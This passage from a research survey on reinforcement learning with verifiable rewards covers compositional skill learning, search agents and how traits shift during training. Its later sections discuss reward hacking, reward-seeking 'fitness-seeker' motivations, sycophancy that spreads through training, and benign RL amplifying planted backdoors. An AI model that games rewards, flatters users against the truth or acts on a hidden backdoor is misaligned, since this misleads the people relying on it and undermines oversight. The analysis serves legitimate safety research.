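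The reply is convincing for the staged rewards in DELTA. Test cases rank programs without showing how to write a better one, and the model wrote every successful program itself. The reply is much less convincing for Cai and colleagues' curriculum, because their teacher supplied complete solutions. REGEX is an intermediate case. It contained no solutions to HAS, but a designer going by difficulty alone would have had no reason to choose it over the number puzzles, so the choice gave the model some information about the method. For the multiplication mixture, the designer only had to include problems of every length. Many important tasks can't be scaled down so easily, though, and a designer who can't solve a task may not know which easier tasks would lead to it.

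Zhu and colleagues tried to train a model on groups of failed answers without partial credit or easier tasks. They found that when the model failed a problem it would soon solve, its uncertainty about the next token was more concentrated near the start of the answer. Their method therefore ranks the failures in a group by how much of this uncertainty comes early and penalizes the highest-ranked most, on the theory that the model can still change course at that point. It raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME, or three problems, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 exam, or two problems. These gains are small, and lucky guesses could account for some of them.

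### Examples that stay unlearned despite correct answers

A first success doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to solve a problem reliably. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed mathematics problems that a model initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. They call a problem unlearnable if the model produced correct answers to it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end of training. They separately counted problems that the model never answered correctly during training.

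| Model | Learned | Unlearned despite correct rollouts | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some problems changed category between three training runs. The model fails to learn many hard problems for lack of correct rollouts, but it fails to learn the unlearnable ones even when it has correct rollouts to train on. The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained when Chen and colleagues made sure that every group of eight answers used for an update included one correct answer, reusing earlier answers where necessary. A separate run on only the unlearnable problems, with 64 rollouts per problem, brought no meaningful improvement. Removing the KL penalty or loosening GRPO's clipping made no difference.

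Many of the correct answers came from poor reasoning. One problem asks for the volume of a region in which no coordinate may be negative. The model described a flat square with corners at negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got 32, the right answer. Rewarding this response reinforces steps that won't work on other problems. But faulty reasoning can't fully explain the failure to learn these problems, because the smallest model also failed to learn them from a larger model's correct responses.

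Chen and colleagues also compared the parameter changes that training on correct answers to different problems would produce. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems, so practice on the other problems was unlikely to help. They then had a stronger model write similar problems and break the unlearnable ones into subproblems. The small model learned the subproblems well but improved only slightly on the original problems, and much of that improvement was probably overfitting. Training on the other problems first didn't help. Training on easier tasks doesn't always help a model learn harder ones, even when the easier tasks seem like suitable preparation.

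Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of RLVR. Since imitation failed too, the limitation may come more from what these small models had learned earlier than from RL. In longer runs, accuracy on some unlearnable problems rose suddenly, but accuracy on other problems fell at the same time, which suggests memorization. Training a Llama model on 20 billion more tokens before RL made its parameter changes for hard problems more similar to those for other problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether RL could then teach the model the problems it had failed to learn.

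## New combinations of known skills, in answers and in tool use

The model that learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles could already name the right method but had to learn to carry it out. RL might also teach a model to combine skills that it has learned only separately, which could give it many new abilities without any new basic skill. Two controlled experiments tested this and had opposite results.

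### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters. One removes any letter that repeats the letter before it, and another adds the reversed string to the end. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess what they do from their names.

In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definition of a single function and worked out its output for various strings. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorize what each function does. The second stage was RL. In the main version, the problems applied one function to the output of another. For the string "tiheass", the two functions above give first "tiheas" and then "tiheassaehit".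 The prompt showed only the functions' names, and the reward depended only on the final string. The test problems combined functions that did not occur in the RL problems.

| Second stage of training | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 5% | about 1% |
| RL on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| RL on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
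| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

A model that gets single functions right 90% of the time should solve about 81% of pairs if it can chain them. The model trained on single functions solved fewer than 25%, so knowing the functions was not enough. Yuan and colleagues had another model sort responses to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, and more than a third misread it. After RL on pairs, no response ignored the nesting, and most remaining errors were in the output of a single function.

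The starting model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so the gain there could be ordinary sharpening. Five-function problems are a better test. On these, a model trained with RL on single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no new skills partly because their base models could already solve most of the test problems given many attempts, so there was little reason for RL to teach anything new.

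The skill also carried over to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks and then applied RL only to the string problems. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, compared with about 20% after RL on single string functions. A model that had not been fine-tuned on the Countdown basics failed completely.

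A sceptic could reply that Llama had seen a great deal of nested code in pretraining and may already have known how to read it. Each of the roughly 116,000 worked examples in the first stage used only one function, which may have taught the model to answer as if there were always one. RL would then have restored an old ability, which could also help with Countdown. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* similarly objects that in a large pretrained model it is hard to separate learning to compose from amplifying patterns of composition that pretraining already supported. The fine-tuning control is partial evidence against this explanation. If the first stage had only suppressed the ability, imitating correct solutions to pairs should have restored it, but this raised accuracy on pairs to only 15%.

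### Choosing between two methods

*Select and Improve*, which reported that RL could not teach composition from scratch, used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10. Each prompt gave the numbers new, random names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations on a known number, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, suppose adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from the result, giving 2 and then 10. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order and produces an equation, x + 4 = 3, that the model still has to solve.

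The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five steps. They trained one copy on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three solved roughly 80% of new problems of that length. The researchers then ran RL on problems with six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy on problems of this longer length before and after RL.

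| Solutions in the SFT data | Finding the result | Finding the starting number | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

Before RL, the copy that knew both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to reason forward when it had to find the result and backward when it had to find the starting number, which the researchers call strategy selection. The copies that knew only one method never learned the other, even though they kept failing about nine in ten of the problems that required it.

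RL also made the methods more reliable, which the researchers call strategy improvement. The backward-only copy had no other method to choose, yet its success rate at finding the starting number rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. It improved only when the RL problems were harder than those in the SFT data. After RL on problems with two to five steps, its success rate fell to 25.6%. The paper cites December 2025 experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in which RL on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining strengthened the model's reasoning and helped it with harder problems.

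When a model learns to select the right strategy for each problem, it can look as if RL has only made one strategy more common. When 90% of the RL problems asked for a result, about 90% of the model's solutions used forward reasoning. The model had learned when to use forward reasoning, but the solution counts alone would suggest that RL had simply amplified it. The growth of habits such as backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have a similar explanation.

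### Why the two experiments disagree

In *Select and Improve*, RL on chains of problems helped only if the SFT data included two-problem chains. The paper doesn't test why Yuan and colleagues found otherwise, but the two set-ups differ in many ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | *Select and Improve* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion |
| Fine-tuning before RL | about 116,000 of the model's own solutions, 2 passes | 2,048 solutions in a fixed format, 20 passes |
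| Shortest chains in RL | 2 functions | 3 problems |
| Number of RL problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| KL weight | 0 | 0.05 |

The length of the RL problems is the most likely cause. Llama could sometimes solve the pairs it trained on, and those successes gave RL something to reinforce. The smaller model had to start with chains of three. If it solved such a chain once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight would contain a success. Chains of two in the SFT data may have helped mainly by making the first successes possible, much as partial credit did in DELTA. Moving the chains of two from the SFT data to the RL data would test this.

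The fine-tuning may also matter, because twenty passes over solutions in one format probably left the smaller model with little variety in how it answered, and RL needs variety to find something better. The KL penalty is a less likely cause, because with a weight of 0.05 the best policy could still multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(20), or about 485 million.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two RL runs that differed only in their training problems. They reused 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and added ten rules that determine which earlier results each step uses as input. They first trained a model on worked solutions to chains of three operations. They then ran 300 steps of RL, both times from this same model, on either single operations or chains of three. On new chains of four, accuracy was 4.8% before RL, 14.8% after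 RL on single operations and 42.6% after RL on chains of three.

So the choice of RL problems makes a large difference even when the starting model has seen composition. But all the models had seen it, so the experiment can't show whether RL can teach composition to a model that hadn't.

In a further test, Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the RL problems but kept them in the SFT data, and accuracy on chains that needed those functions dropped. Adding the functions back as single problems did little for accuracy on longer chains, but adding them back inside chains recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another test, they left four functions out of the SFT data but kept them in the RL data. RL did not make up for the omission, and accuracy on new chains of three was 36% after RL, compared with 55% when SFT had covered every function.

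RL produced the best results on new combinations when none of the chains it trained on had appeared in the SFT data, and the worst when all of them had. A study that runs RL on combinations its model has already learned to imitate may therefore underestimate how well RL can teach new ones.

### How reweighting can produce a new combination

Kong and colleagues also give a condition for when RL strengthens a useful choice, such as passing the result of the first step to the third. Suppose the choice occurs in a share p of the rollouts. Rollouts with it succeed at a rate r₁, those without it at a rate r₀, and the overall success rate is r. Among the successful rollouts, the choice is then more common than before by

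p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)/r.

If the choice occurs in 10% of rollouts, and rollouts succeed 30% of the time with it and 5% without it, the overall success rate is 7.5% and the choice appears in 40% of the successful rollouts. If the choice never occurs, or doesn't help, RL won't systematically reinforce it.

This reweights a single choice, but it can still lead to new combinations because the same choice is useful in problems that use other functions. A model that has learned to pass one function's result to the next can do so with functions it has never used together. Kong and colleagues prove that known parts will fit together in a new problem if training has shown a compatible choice wherever two of them meet. Their proof assumes that training has separated the parts correctly, which is hard to verify in a real model.

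### Practising the parts or the whole

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to combine mathematical skills by training them on the individual skills. They built 40 kinds of problem that a program can generate and solve, and trained Qwen models with RL. In one example, the models practise finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and are then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models improved on harder versions of the problems they had practised, but only slightly on problems that combined skills.

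They improved little or not at all on problems that needed a new approach. One such problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, given n − 1 copies of each. Listing the cases works for short words but becomes impractical for long ones. It is easier to count all 3^n possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

Yuan and colleagues think *OMEGA* found little composition because its training included no combined problems, which fits their own result with RL on single functions. But *OMEGA* is also a harder test. Its designers avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after another, and nested string functions can be solved that way. Success with nested functions therefore doesn't show that RL on combined problems would have worked in *OMEGA*.

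A comparison using data structures, the standard ways programs store information, separates these difficulties. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences of them. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0. A sequence might start with that insertion, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which leaves [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies trained on small problems for the same number of steps and were tested on larger ones.

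Practice on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. The gap was wider when sequences mixed insertions with deletions than when they repeated one operation, and widest when the model had to work on two branches separately and then combine their results. There, the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as problems grew, although it got nearly all the single operations right. The copy trained on whole problems did much better, but its accuracy also dropped sharply with size.

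The comparison slightly favours training on whole problems, because each sequence contains several operations, which gives more practice per rollout. But extra practice can't explain the result with branches, since both copies had almost mastered the single operations. He and colleagues point to two other causes. Small errors multiply over a long sequence, and each operation leaves the data in a state that may never have appeared in training on single operations.

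They also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions generated by a program. This version did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, while the RL version's performance dropped less. Yuan and colleagues found a similar advantage for RL over fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, so the quality of the program's solutions is probably not the whole explanation.

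Training on whole problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems and 69.4% after RL on chains of two. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.5% and 78.4%. These models could already solve many of the chains without training on chains, so the gains are mostly in reliability.

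Some combinations remain harder than others with the same number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, the model could use more numbers than in training and build trees with shapes it had not practised, so it had learned more than a set of fixed templates. It mastered balanced trees first, such as (a + b) × (c + d), but still struggled with trees that grow to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

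### Merging several steps into one

In most of these tasks, a model can solve a combined problem by taking known steps in sequence. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* tests whether RL can also teach a model to merge steps. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar, so they knew everything it had seen. Each rule replaces a short string with a single letter. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained long chains of such single steps in both directions. In RL, the model had to reduce a long word to one letter. The reward depended only on the format and the last letter, not on whether the steps in between were valid.

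Answers were limited to 256 tokens. A solution that wrote out every step would just fit at the lowest of five difficulty levels, but not at higher ones. To stay within the limit, the model had to take shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 at the two highest levels. After RL, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. At first, RL mainly strengthened single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had used most of the shortcuts at earlier checkpoints, so it was mostly reusing methods it had built up rather than finding them by chance each time.

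Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions worked faster at first but soon levelled off. That version tried many shortcuts too, but far more of them were invalid. GRPO's use of failures explains the difference. Suppose a group of G rollouts contains n successes, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the scores of all the rollouts that contain the shortcut gives

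√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The total is positive only if the shortcut is more common among successes than among failures. If a group of 16 has four successes, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and six failures, then it appears in 25% of the successes and 50% of the failures. The total is −1.73, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Fine-tuning on successes alone would train the model to imitate the shortcut, because the training data would leave out the six failures.

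Whether RL produced shortcuts also depended on how the single steps were arranged in the pretraining data. Shortcuts developed reliably only when that data contained many reductions in a row. Far fewer developed in a control run where the data had about as many reductions but they were more scattered among other steps.

The researchers repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught it to remove one gate at a time, under invented names that hid what each gate did. It then rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four rising levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that neither training stage had demonstrated or required, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. The model applied this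 shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, while the starting model never used a shortcut it had not been shown.

The expansion is partly an artifact of the token limit, since the starting models might have solved many of the same problems step by step if they had room for longer answers. The first experiment is still unusually good evidence that RL can form a new procedure, because the pretraining data contained no examples of such a procedure for RL to bring out. RL did this by reweighting. The pretrained model must occasionally have skipped a step by accident, and RL reinforced the skips that led to correct answers more often than to wrong ones.

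### Agents that search before they answer

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine, over several rounds before it answers. Tools give it another way to combine skills, because it can use the result of one search to choose the next. A pilot study by He and colleagues found early signs that practice on single skills also transfers poorly to longer tasks with tools.

Pass@k counts only attempts, so it can't distinguish an agent that needs more attempts from one that needs more searches within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction. The paper estimates it with the pass@k formula, counting an attempt as correct only if it succeeds within T rounds.

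With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. The second limit matters for "bridge" questions, such as "What is the nationality of this film's director?" The agent has to identify the director before it can search for their nationality. More attempts with a single search each don't help unless the model already knows or guesses part of the answer.

Zhai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, half bridge questions and half comparisons that need two independent searches. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT on one worked example per question. Each search covered only ten paragraphs, two of which contained the answer. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved within 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt where it could search. The last two columns compare RL with the starting model.

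| Test questions | Starting model | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the RL-trained agent scored 33.5% with one attempt, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%. It overtook the starting model at about four attempts, and its lead grew to 4 points at 64 attempts. This is the reverse of the crossover in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on tasks that require one search to build on another.

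The numbers are too small for such a firm conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The mathematics row shows how easily questions move between solved and unsolved, with three gained and three lost after training that included no mathematics. The starting model could also have a success rate of up to 4.6% on a question it failed 64 times. Accuracy with one attempt fell, which is odd because the reward measures exactly that. A run that didn't improve this accuracy on new questions of the same kind is weak evidence about what successful RL does.

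The contrast with SFT is stronger. The RL copy solved nine bridge questions that the SFT copy missed, and missed only one that the SFT copy solved. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. SFT also narrowed the agent's behaviour. Over 64 attempts at a question, the SFT copy averaged 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL copy. Because both copies trained on the same questions, Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the RL copy learning from its own exploration. But the SFT copy learned from 200 worked examples and the RL copy from about 16,000 of its own attempts, so the amount and variety of the training data could explain much of the gap.

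They describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which RL shifted probability towards search strategies the starting model already used. The agent levelled off at two rounds of search both before and after training. They say the improvement lies mainly in how the agent uses what it finds, because the starting model predicted the trained agent's reasoning less well than its search terms. But when they gave one model's search results to the other, the differences in accuracy were within the noise and slightly favoured better searching as the explanation. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agent improved more at searching or at using what it found.

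*KARL*, the study of knowledge agents in which the whole pass@k curve rose, reports a larger effect. The trained agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with sixteen. That is a big practical gain, but sixteen attempts is few compared with the thousands researchers use in mathematics. A question that the starting model solves once in 100 attempts has only a 15% chance of being solved in sixteen, but would almost certainly be solved in 1,000. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the starting model would catch up with more attempts.

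Allowing a large number of attempts is harder to justify for agents, because each attempt can take so long. Microsoft AI's median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes, and at that length 1,024 attempts at one task would take 66 days if run one after another. For tasks like that, most users have no practical way to use an ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts, so RL that makes it appear in half of attempts gives them something new.

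## Whether training pulls models towards the highest reward or keeps their old habits

Rewards change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model trained only on arithmetic may start to agree with the user more often or write in fragments, even though the reward depended on neither. A trait here means any property of responses that a person or program can score, whether or not it affects the reward. Some researchers expect RL to move traits towards whatever earns the most reward, while others expect trained models to keep most of their original habits.

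### Two expectations

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, applies the first expectation to motivations. It calls a motivation "fit" if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A model that tried to score well on every task would earn reward almost everywhere, so training might favour that motivation over a wish to help the user, which sometimes lowers the score. Redwood Research treats this reward-seeking as one of a family of highly fit motivations, but says it is "far from certain" that models will develop any of them, partly because developers may be able to make well-meaning motivations earn nearly as much reward.

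The usual evidence that training pulls models towards the highest reward is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that developers have reported it in their recent frontier models. But reward hacking also fits the view that models keep their old habits, because a model that occasionally tries to cheat already has a habit that the reward can strengthen.

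Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for the second expectation in 2022 with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". He argued that a reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that this doesn't require the trained model to aim at reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that RL can only score the behaviours and motivations that a model explores. The paper draws on the Persona Selection Model, in which a model's behaviour depends on high-level features that it uses to simulate characters. If that is right, RL may largely select among characters the model could already simulate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cites recent industry reports that most safety-relevant behaviours are in place before RL begins.

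The KL-regularized optimum depends on both the reward and the model's old habits, since it multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The disagreement is about which matters more in real training runs.

### How one update changes a trait

Let π_t(y) be the probability of response y at training step t, and let s(y) be its trait score, for example 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The level of the trait is its average score,

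T_t = Σ π_t(y) s(y).

Write ω(y) for the factor by which one update changes the probability of y, so that ω(y) = π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y). The change in the trait is then

T_{t+1} − T_t = Σ π_t(y) ω(y) s(y) − Σ π_t(y) s(y).

The new probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and multiplying the second sum by that average changes nothing. The right-hand side is therefore the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

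T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω, s).

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this result and identifies it as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

Suppose that users have suggested an answer to each question, and that an update makes correct responses 20% more likely and wrong ones 20% less likely.

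| Kind of response | Share before | Factor ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, disagrees | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Agreement with the user rises from 40% to 44%. The covariance gives the same 4-point increase, since the average of ω times s is 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44, and subtracting 0.40 leaves 0.04. The reward depends only on correctness, but agreement rises because 60% of the correct responses agree with the user, compared with 20% of the wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. If agreement were equally common among correct and wrong responses, it would stay at 40%.

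A trait that none of these responses shows, such as asking the user for clarification, scores 0 in every row, so its covariance with ω is also 0. The trait stays at zero even if asking would have earned the highest reward.

No trait is absent from a language model, but the samples can easily miss a rare one. DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per training step for R1-Zero. If 1 response in 10,000 shows a trait, only 5% of steps that size include an example. In the other 95%, the rewards don't measure how well the trait works. Its rate can still drift, because updates from other responses change parameters that also affect the trait.

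Soubki and colleagues checked the equation in a simulation small enough to compute exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality score determined each answer's chance of earning a reward, and the trait was correlated with quality but did not itself affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

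The equation gains a second term if the scores themselves change during an update:

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov(ω, s_t) + average of ω(s_{t+1} − s_t).

The first term is called selection and the second transmission. Transmission is zero for traits of the text itself, such as whether it agrees with the user, because they don't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Transmission can be nonzero for traits inside the network. If training raised a feature's activation by 0.1 on every text without changing any of the probabilities, selection would be 0 and transmission 0.1.

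The Price equation follows from its definitions, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can only test how well a limited number of samples estimates the covariance. The equation also requires ω, which nobody knows until after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes rather than a forecast.

### A hint that the reward never mentions

Their main experiment measured sycophancy, here the tendency to adopt an answer because someone has suggested it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In one example, they told the model that another person suggested D, then asked it to choose the value of (36 + 22) × 6 from 356, 344, 359 and 348. This hint was correct, since D was 348. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across training conditions, and a control condition had no hints. They rewarded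 the model for the correct answer, whatever the hint.

Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. For the test, Soubki and colleagues paired each of 512 questions with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another.

| Correct hints during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
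|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the covariance estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy.

The threshold is close to the expected 25%. A blind guess among four options is right that often, so copying a hint beats guessing only if the hints are right more often.

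The sycophantic runs ended far below the highest reward. The control model learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the test questions correctly without a hint, whereas a model that copies hints is right only half the time when half the hints are wrong. GRPO has trouble correcting this because a question provides no training signal once all eight responses to it copy the same hint. A habit that was rewarded early can therefore keep the model from learning a better one. Ordinary RLVR runs also fall short of the highest reward, as the gap between trained models' accuracy and the base model's pass@256 suggests, but here the model ended up with a worse method. Longer training or a larger model might have prevented that.

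The cause of the sycophancy is easy to identify in this experiment because the researchers built it in. In a production run with many kinds of task and reward, the covariance would show that a trait had spread but not which part of the training caused it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo published the paper on December 3, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and reports that tests across different RL pipelines and models verified the framework. Apollo wants to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause. It also wants to use measurements to settle arguments about how traits change, since most of those arguments have been qualitative.

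### Rare behaviours can take over or disappear

A behaviour that is rare before RL can become common after it. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that the rate of a planted behaviour rose from 0–0.2% before RL to 40–98% afterwards on inputs like those in training.

Developers could easily overlook a trait that rare. At a rate of 0.2%, a test of 100 responses would have an 82% chance of missing it, while a single training step with 512 rollouts would have a 64% chance of including it. If the trait raises the reward, training can begin to reinforce it before any evaluator has seen it.

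Training can also make rare behaviours rarer, even useful ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes base models that learned from text about choosing between a key and a hammer. The key usually works, but after enough failures it is better to switch to the hammer. Before RL, the models closely reproduced the habits in their training text. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Bayes' rule gives 21% and 57%.

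RL made these models more decisive. It lowered the probability of switching to the hammer to 10% after one failure, when switching was not yet worthwhile, and raised it to 77% after two, when it was. A model that only copies its training text spreads its choices in proportion to the evidence, whereas a reward for success favours the better option every time. In this case the trained model moved towards the highest reward by reweighting two actions it already took often.

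The researchers then made switching rare in the training text and ran the same RL. The models now seldom tried the hammer, so RL had few successful uses of the hammer to reinforce, while it kept reinforcing the key. RL cut the base models' already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The models' starting habits therefore determined whether the same kind of reward made switching more or less common.

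### How far the policy moves

Many policies can earn the same reward, so the highest reward alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the policies that solve a new task, RL reaches those closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

They illustrate this with a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0 is an acceptable answer for a picture of a 4. Suppose that for one such picture the network starts with 50% on 4, 19% on 8, 1% on 0 and 30% on odd digits. The closest policy that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, which gives about 71% to 4, 27% to 8 and 1% to 0. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. SFT that trains the network to always answer 0 could produce a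 policy that is just as accurate, but that policy's KL divergence would be log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting policy. One condition is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which may not hold for a neural network. The theorem also doesn't account for finite sampling. In Lochab and colleagues' toy model, finite sampling led training to favour one correct output instead of preserving the original proportions of correct outputs.

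In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with both GRPO and SFT and under dozens of settings. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks to see what it had forgotten. Where the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved the older abilities much better. A curve based only on the KL divergence, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the digit experiment.

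Using the model's own samples seems to matter more than using RL. On the chemistry questions, a method that reinforced the model's correct answers and ignored its wrong ones behaved much like GRPO, while one that learned from outside examples, including wrong answers to avoid, behaved much like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels for the digits lay closest to the starting network. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than the one trained with RL.

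*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this account. In its experiments too, GRPO moved the model less and caused less forgetting than SFT. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

Distance in parameters is a worse guide. Earlier work had found that RL changes only a small share of a model's parameters. In their own runs, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a 16-bit number format that rounded many small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically.

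RL's Razor doesn't imply that the trained model will behave like the starting one. If the responses that earn a reward have a total starting probability of one in a million, even the closest successful policy has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the starting model. A small divergence can also allow a large change in one trait. Raising the share of responses that flatter the user from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 3.8, or an average of less than 0.004 per token in a 1,000-token response, so the two models could be nearly indistinguishable at most tokens.

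### When the reward ignores the wording

Most RLVR rewards depend on the final answer and leave the reasoning before it unconstrained. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine how far that reasoning can move from ordinary language. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human writing to the model's, averaged over prompts:

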